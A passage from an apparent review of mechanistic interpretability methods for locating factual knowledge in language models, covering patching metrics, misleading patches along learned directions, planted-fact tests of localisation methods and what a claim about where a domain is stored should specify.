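Results also depend on the metric. If patching a head lowers the probability of "Jones" from 1% to 0.5%, the change looks negligible, but the score of "Jones" has fallen by about 0.7 relative to the alternatives. A rise of the same size would take a probability of 40% to about 57%. A study that measures probabilities can therefore overlook parts of the model that push against the right answer, because in the corrupted run there is little probability left to lose. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing names and measuring the difference between the scores of two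 answers.

A third choice is whether to look for the parts of a model that produce the answer or the parts that activate them. Yu and Ananiadou separate the two in GPT2-large and Llama-7B in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They compared eight ways of scoring MLP neurons by setting each method's ten highest-scoring neurons to zero. The best score was the increase in the answer's log probability when a neuron's output is added to the residual stream. The neurons that directly produced answers were all in deep layers, in both attention and MLP blocks. The MLP neurons that helped to activate them were in shallow and middle layers.

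Studies may disagree about depth partly because they measure different effects. A method that measures a component's direct contribution to the output will favour late layers, while one that also includes its effects through later components can favour earlier layers. Both results can be right, but they look incompatible when both are described as "where the model stores the fact".

### Patches that open an unused path

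Makelov and colleagues found a more surprising problem with patching along a learned direction. The patch can change the answer through a path that the model doesn't use on either prompt. Their direction combines two others:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but does not affect the output. The dormant direction can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

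Take an MLP block with two neurons. The first is disconnected because its value vector is zero, and the second can change the answer. Prompt A gives the activations (4, 0) and prompt B gives (0, 0). Copying the whole vector from A to B changes only the first neuron, so the answer stays the same. But v is (0.71, 0.71), and the readings along it are 2.83 for A and 0 for B. Patching along v therefore gives

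(0, 0) + 2.83·(0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2)

The second neuron is now active, and the answer can change, although this neuron was at zero in both original runs.

Disconnected directions are common in real MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Training a direction to change the answer may produce one that combines a disconnected direction with a direction that does affect the stream, even if the block plays almost no part in the task.

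Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this on the sentences about John and Mary. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching along one direction in an MLP block reduced the score difference between the two names by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. The paper adds that limiting the size of the patch would not prevent the problem, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the activations. In the two-neuron example, the patch has length 2.83 and the full difference has length 4.

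Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit. A ROME edit could therefore work by activating a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This could explain why the link between tracing and editing is weak.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that "illusion" is the wrong word. They argue that the same situation arises with ordinary patching and that these effects are real facts about how networks represent information. The intervention does show something the network can do, but a bank that wants to know how its model reached a lending decision needs the path the model used, not one that is active only under intervention. Comparing the patch with one of the whole component is a quick way to notice the discrepancy, though backup components or cancelling effects can also make a whole-component patch look weak.

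### Testing methods on planted facts

Most tests of localisation methods lack a known right answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created one by planting information. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorised the text. They then scored each localisation method by the share of the corresponding neurons it found. Picking 1% of all neurons at random would find about 1% of the chosen ones.

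A second test used text that the models had memorised in their original training. It switched off the neurons each method selected, then measured how much of the target text the model could still reproduce and whether it could still reproduce other memorised texts.

Both tests ranked five methods in the same order, and Chang and colleagues consider all five promising. Hard Concrete, which they adapted from a technique for making networks smaller, performed best. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. However, every method selected neurons that also mattered for other memorised texts, so none could isolate a single sequence cleanly.

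The agreement between the tests is encouraging because each makes up for a weakness in the other. When researchers plant text in random neurons, they know which neurons a method should find, but those neurons may not resemble the places where ordinary training stores information. The planted text also relies on the rest of the network, which already encodes the grammar and most of the words. The second test uses naturally memorised text, but researchers have no right answer to compare the results with.

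The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) lets researchers compare more methods on common tasks. One of its two tracks tests methods that find the model components behind a behaviour, and the other tests methods that find a specified variable in the activations. On the second track, distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. The benchmark doesn't test financial knowledge, so it can help researchers choose a method but can't confirm where that knowledge sits in a model.

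These results don't show that every map is an artefact. Zhang and Nanda explicitly avoid calling the results obtained with noise illusory. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the residual stream for the position of a name, then confirmed its role with further experiments. Methods that recover planted facts must also be detecting something real. Most of the faults are specific enough to suggest a control, such as a second kind of corruption, a patch of the whole component or a set of rewordings. Better controls would not remove superposition or redundancy, though, so a careful study may still find the knowledge spread over many parts of the model.

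### What a claim about a domain must state

Two studies can be compared only if their claims are specific enough to conflict. For a domain such as finance, a claim about location should state:

- **The knowledge tested.** This means the actual questions, and how many the intact model answered correctly. A result about chief executives may not extend to accounting rules.
- **The units.** Neurons, heads, layers and directions give different answers. For a learned direction, the claim should also state what the training rewarded.
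- **The number of units allowed.** Results at several sizes are better than one, because almost any domain will look localised if the researcher can remove enough of the model.
- **The intervention.** Setting an activation to zero, replacing it with one from another prompt and changing a weight test different things. A patching study also needs to give the corruption and the score.
- **The controls.** These should include equally many random units from the same layers, and questions from a closely related subject as well as a distant one.
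- **The rewordings.** Some wordings and formats should play no part in selecting the units, so that they can test whether the result depends on the question.

The Bloomberg group's CEO experiment meets several of these requirements, but it still needs random neurons from matching layers and questions in other words.
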